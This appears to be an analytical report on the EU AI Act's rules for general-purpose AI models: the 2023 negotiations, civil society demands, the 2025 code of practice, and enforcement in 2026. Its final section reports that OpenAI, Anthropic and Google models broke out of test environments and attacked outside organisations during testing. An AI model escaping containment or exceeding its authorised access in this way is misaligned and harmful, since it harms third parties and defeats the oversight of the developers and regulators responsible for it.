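The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, refuses information or denies access to a model. *Article 101*, on the European Commission's website, caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Because €15 million could exceed a start-up's entire revenue, the governments' worry about young companies has some basis here, although fines must be proportionate and the Commission must take into account what the developer promised in a code.

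### Who must assess risks to fundamental rights?

Parliament's Article 28b would have made every foundation model developer identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. In the final Act, only developers of models with systemic risk have a comparable duty. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Discrimination by a widely used model might qualify, though a flaw that older and weaker models share is harder to fit into the definition.

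The Act also requires assessments from companies and agencies further down the chain. The firm that builds the hiring tool must consider risks to applicants' rights, because recruitment is a high-risk use. Some deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use high-risk systems, must carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, which Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch had demanded. The Council's December announcement described this as a duty of deployers without saying that many would be exempt. Article 27 limits it mainly to public bodies such as welfare offices, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in banking and insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys the hiring tool does not have to do the assessment.

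The model's developer is best placed to find a bias in the training data but often has no duty to look for it, while the small firm downstream does. The researchers backed by AlgorithmWatch had warned against this division of labour.

### Is outside evaluation compulsory?

The AI Act does not require independent external testing. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who must do it. The explanatory *Recital 114* refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a developer can use its own staff. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* gave the same reading of the recital when the first draft of the code of practice went further.

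*Article 92* on the European Commission's website still lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through a technical interface, or even to its source code. This is a strong power, but a regulator has to decide to use it, whereas independent audits at fixed intervals would have happened whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

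On independent audits, the deal fell further short of Spain's October plan than of Parliament's text. Under Spain's plan, independent auditors would have vetted very capable models at regular intervals, according to Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Notes* (2023). Parliament's text, which KEI's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces, mentions independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method. BEUC complained after the deal that the Act did not require third-party audits of the models, but Parliament's text, which BEUC had urged negotiators to follow, might not have required them either.

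### The demands compared

| Demand | Parliament's text | Non-paper | Final Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers | Yes, for all foundation models | Model cards under a code, no sanctions at first | Yes, in two tiers | Met (Articles 53 and 55) |
| Enforcement | Fines | Publicity; sanctions possible later | Commission can investigate and fine | Met (Articles 92 and 101) |
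| Responsibility on the original developer | Reduce risks and inform downstream providers | Inform them through the model card | Inform them; reduce risks only in the upper tier | Partly met (Articles 53 and 55) |
| Coverage beyond the largest models | Full duties whatever the size | Model cards for all | Basic duties for all; safety duties for the most capable | Partly met (Articles 51 and 53) |
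| Developers assess risks to fundamental rights | All developers | No | Only where the risk is systemic | Partly met (Article 55) |
| Rights assessments by users of high-risk systems | Yes | Not mentioned | Mainly public bodies and some financial uses | Partly met (Article 27) |
| Outside checks | Independent experts as one possible method | A governance body could check model cards | Optional, though the Commission can order an evaluation | Not met as a routine duty (Articles 55 and 92) |
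| Transparency about training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Not mentioned | Public summary of all training content, for all GPAI models | Met (Article 53) |

The Act goes further than Parliament's position on training data, because the summary developers must publish of that data covers more than copyrighted work, and open-source developers must publish one too. The summary's usefulness depends on how much detail the template requires, since a developer could otherwise describe billions of web pages in a few vague lines.

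### The organisations' reactions

None of the four organisations treated the deal as a victory. BEUC called it "underwhelming" and complained of an "over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate", but welcomed consumers' new rights to complain to an authority and to sue as a group. The criticism about goodwill is too strong for the model rules, since the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. It fits testing better, because developers still choose the testers.

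AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the transparency duties but said his organisation had pushed for much more, including protection for click workers, the low-paid people who label training data. The final articles on GPAI models do not mention these workers. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* credited Parliament with "key safeguards" and blamed the member states for failing to protect people where they most needed it. It also objected that developers would have a say in whether their own systems counted as high-risk, the loophole that all four organisations had opposed in September.

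EDRi and Access Now reacted mainly to the deal's rules on police AI. Hours before the deal, they and AlgorithmWatch, but not BEUC, had signed EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). The letter did not mention foundation models. It called on negotiators to reject police systems that predict crime, sort people by biometric traits or claim to read emotions, and it opposed mass biometric surveillance and blanket exemptions for national security.

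The negotiators did not meet the letter's demands on most of these points. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for victims, prevent terrorist attacks or find people suspected of serious crimes, with judicial authorisation. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not police or border guards. The ban on predictive policing covers some judgements about individuals but not systems that predict where crime will occur.

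EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledged that some protections had been won but said the law had not put people's rights "front and center". Ella Jakubowska, its senior policy adviser, said it was hard to be excited about a law that took steps to legalise live facial recognition across the EU. Breton described the result as a full ban with three exceptions. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* replied that it was "a guidebook on how to use a technology" that has no place in a democracy.

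Parliament may have accepted these rules in return for the duties on foundation models. Agence Europe reported that negotiators agreed on foundation models first and turned to policing on 8 December, when the Council "seemed to have the upper hand". That order is consistent with a trade, but it could also reflect how much the governments cared about each subject. Most of them wanted freedom for their police, while only a few had led the opposition to rules for foundation models.

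### Did the letters change the result?

ControlAI lists among its achievements that it "defeated" the exemption for foundation models. It gives no evidence that its campaign caused the result, and the exemption had more powerful opponents. Parliament had voted for binding duties in June, and its representatives walked out over the issue on 10 November, two weeks before the first known letters against the non-paper. In its working document of 24 November, Parliament already asked for binding evaluation, cybersecurity rules and a power for the AI Office to examine models, all of which are in the Act. The letters from AI4People and the German experts came later, so they could not have shaped those demands.

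The Commission was a less consistent opponent. Its compromise of 19 November was weaker than Spain's plan. After the deal, though, Breton said that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had pressed the EU to let developers regulate themselves. He presented the binding rules as a success against that pressure, but did not mention that three EU governments had asked for much the same thing.

France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the Act with one ally, but no fourth government joined them. Spain had proposed binding tiers in October, and the other governments let it return to the talks on 1 December with a revised mandate. The member states' ambassadors approved the final text unanimously in February 2024.

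The letters may have made it more embarrassing for the three governments to bring down the whole Act over this issue, especially in Germany, where prominent AI researchers had warned of a historic failure. But nobody has published minutes or testimony showing that a minister changed position because of a letter. If the letters had been decisive, they would probably also have won something that Parliament's negotiators were not already demanding. Compulsory outside testing, which supporters of Spain's plan wanted, would have been such a gain, but the negotiators left it out. The broad training-data summary is a better candidate, since Open Future had asked for transparency about training data. But authors and composers also had an obvious interest in it, and CISAC, the international federation of their collecting societies, applauded the governments' vote for the Act.

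The organisations probably had more influence earlier, when Parliament was still writing its position. AlgorithmWatch credits civil society's advocacy for the fundamental rights impact assessments. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues likewise conclude in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024) that campaigners secured "some significant improvements" during the law's development, though many were disappointed with the final text. They work for a campaigning organisation and have a reason to see its efforts as effective. Still, their claim is easier to believe than ControlAI's, because campaigners are more likely to change a draft over two years than to overturn three governments' position in two weeks.

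## Have the rules worked as binding obligations since?

The duties on developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. France, Germany and Italy had proposed something similar, a set of rules with no sanctions at first, but under the Act the duties were already law during that year and the period without sanctions had a fixed end.

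The organisations had feared that codes would replace law. The Act's articles on models are short and general, so the code of practice largely determines what developers do to comply.

### What the code requires

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office. Daniel Privitera, who had argued in 2023 for limiting strict rules to the strongest models, was one of the vice-chairs. More than 1,000 developers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups contributed. The experts took comments through a survey and working-group meetings, and held workshops for developers.

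The final version, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI developers. Freshfields' *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and that the copyright chapter replaced "best efforts" promises with firmer commitments. The chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, down from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

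Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what such a developer must do before it releases a model:

1. List the systemic risks that the model could pose, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. Test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria written in advance and leaving a safety margin.
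4. If they are not, add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess it again.

The developer reports all this to the AI Office, with its reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Small companies may give less detail.

The third step leaves much self-regulation in place, because the code sets no common limit on risk and lets each developer decide how much is acceptable. But the developer has to justify its limit to a regulator that can now demand changes, whereas the governance body proposed in the non-paper could only have published suspected violations.

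The code goes further than the Act on outside testing. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and they cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A model that is no riskier than one already assessed is exempt. Supporters of Spain's plan wanted outside checks in 2023, but the Act did not include them. The code provides a version of these checks, though only signatories commit to it, and each developer writes the criteria for choosing its evaluators.

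### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft, published in March 2025, divided systemic risks into a list that developers had to assess and a list "for potential consideration". Risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, went onto the second list. Fortune reported that the official summary described them as risks that developers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

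| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Risks to democratic processes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | A systemic risk to consider | Large-scale disinformation is a systemic risk |
| Second draft | A systemic risk to consider | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, is a systemic risk |
| Third draft | Optional | Optional |
| Final code | Developers must consider it, and must assess it fully if they find that it is systemic | Developers must always assess harmful manipulation, and must consider other risks |

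People who had negotiated the Act protested on 25 March in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They included Axel Voss, Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Spanish presidency. They said that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal, and that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had passed. Benifei told Fortune that he thought American pressure had played a part. He gave no direct evidence, though US Vice President JD Vance had publicly attacked European technology rules in February.

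Sixteen organisations and experts sent Virkkunen a second letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and The Future Society, but not EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch or BEUC. The signatories also objected that the draft made it optional to assess the risk of a model producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

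The drafters had argued that compliance would be easier if the code followed safety frameworks that many companies already used. The civil society letter replied that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to address human rights, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. This objection is strong because companies had chosen which risks to put in their frameworks, so a code that copied their choices would have let them decide what the law covered.

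The drafters also held that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models, much as the three governments had said in 2023. The signatories replied, as the critics had then, that the way a developer trains and adjusts a model can itself create these risks.

The drafters' legal argument was better, since bias that weaker models also show is hard to fit into the Act's definition of systemic risk. But that definition lists fundamental rights, so the drafters could not reasonably make the whole category of risks to those rights optional. At most, they could say that a particular risk to rights fell outside the definition.

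The Commission withheld its position until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, said they looked forward to working with all sides on the final version. Benifei was hopeful after a meeting with the AI Office.

The final code gave the critics part of what they wanted. Signatories must now draw up their list of risks from five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and non-discrimination is among the examples. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) accordingly describes this as something signatories must do. But the code treats only four risks as systemic in every case:

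- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Suppose the hiring firm's supplier has signed the code and its model has systemic risk. The supplier must consider whether the model discriminates against women, but it can conclude that the bias is not systemic, since weaker models share it, and assess it no further under the code. It must report to the AI Office how it identified risks, so an official could challenge the conclusion, but the hiring firm has no right to see that report.

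### Signatories and refusals

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that the 2023 exemption was supposed to protect. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in at least one place, since it provides for outsiders to test a developer's models, which Article 55 does not require.

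Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice still have the same legal duties. Meta has to prove in some other way that it meets all the duties that apply to its models, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Signatories get "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but they do not get immunity, because under the code's own terms following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

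In practice the code also guides the treatment of companies that have not signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters "another way". The code is therefore more than a voluntary promise, and the experts' choices in 2025, including the four risks that always count as systemic, affect companies that never agreed to them.

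### Did the omnibus change the duties?

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI omnibus, which appears to have left GPAI developers' duties unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same duties as the 2024 text. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Before the package passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models.

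The delay still matters to companies that build on models. The hiring firm now has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, instead of August 2026. The developer's duties already apply, so the Act currently requires more of the developer than of the firm, the opposite of what the three governments wanted. But if the model is below the upper tier, the Act doesn't yet require either company to test for bias, though both must still obey the EU's older laws against discrimination.

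From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The signatories of the civil society letter had wanted model developers to assess these risks. The ban is stricter than a duty to assess, but it applies to AI systems, not the models they are built on, so it does not replace testing the models.

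### A year of dialogue, then powers

During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explain their practices and officials suggest improvements. It could not force a developer to open a model for inspection. When OpenAI offered access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the regulators depended on such offers.

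From August 2025, the Act required developers to publish a summary of their training data, but there were no penalties for failing to do so. A year later, many had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This is partly excusable because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. Even so, critics who doubted that publicity alone would make companies disclose their data now have better evidence than they had in 2023.

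Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models and fine developers. It says it can also order a developer to reduce risks, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that dialogue remains its first choice. But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the Commission's AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the limit of its powers.

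The Commission is right on the law, because Article 93 provides for such requests and Article 101 for fines if a developer ignores them. Scannell's practical point is still fair, because the office cannot switch off a model itself, and a recall achieves little once people have downloaded the model's weights. The office also has limited capacity. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

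The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal enquiries. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and then risks a fine.

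Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect a model from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The topics Virkkunen described did not include discrimination, although the Commission's August notice lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks these developers must address.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

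In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that in September Google reported that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

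OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and used its new power to demand more, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. In this small but clear case, the binding rules added something that a voluntary code would not have provided.

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a formal investigation or fined either company.

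The companies may have a good defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. OpenAI had not yet released the models that attacked Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase most naturally means a test that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their models inside it.

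The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code, which both companies signed, gives this view some support because signatories accept that they should manage systemic risks during development as well as after release. But the code is meant to help developers comply with the Act, and it cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

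Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions do not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the EU would have to update the law if the exemption does cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's argument is a good reason to want the law to apply, but it does not establish what the exemption means.

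The incidents are also the clearest evidence so far against the three governments' claim that risk lies in the application of AI. Hugging Face was harmed before any customer had applied the models to anything. Parliament's 2023 text might not have covered the case either, since Article 28b set requirements for developers to meet before releasing a model, not before testing it.
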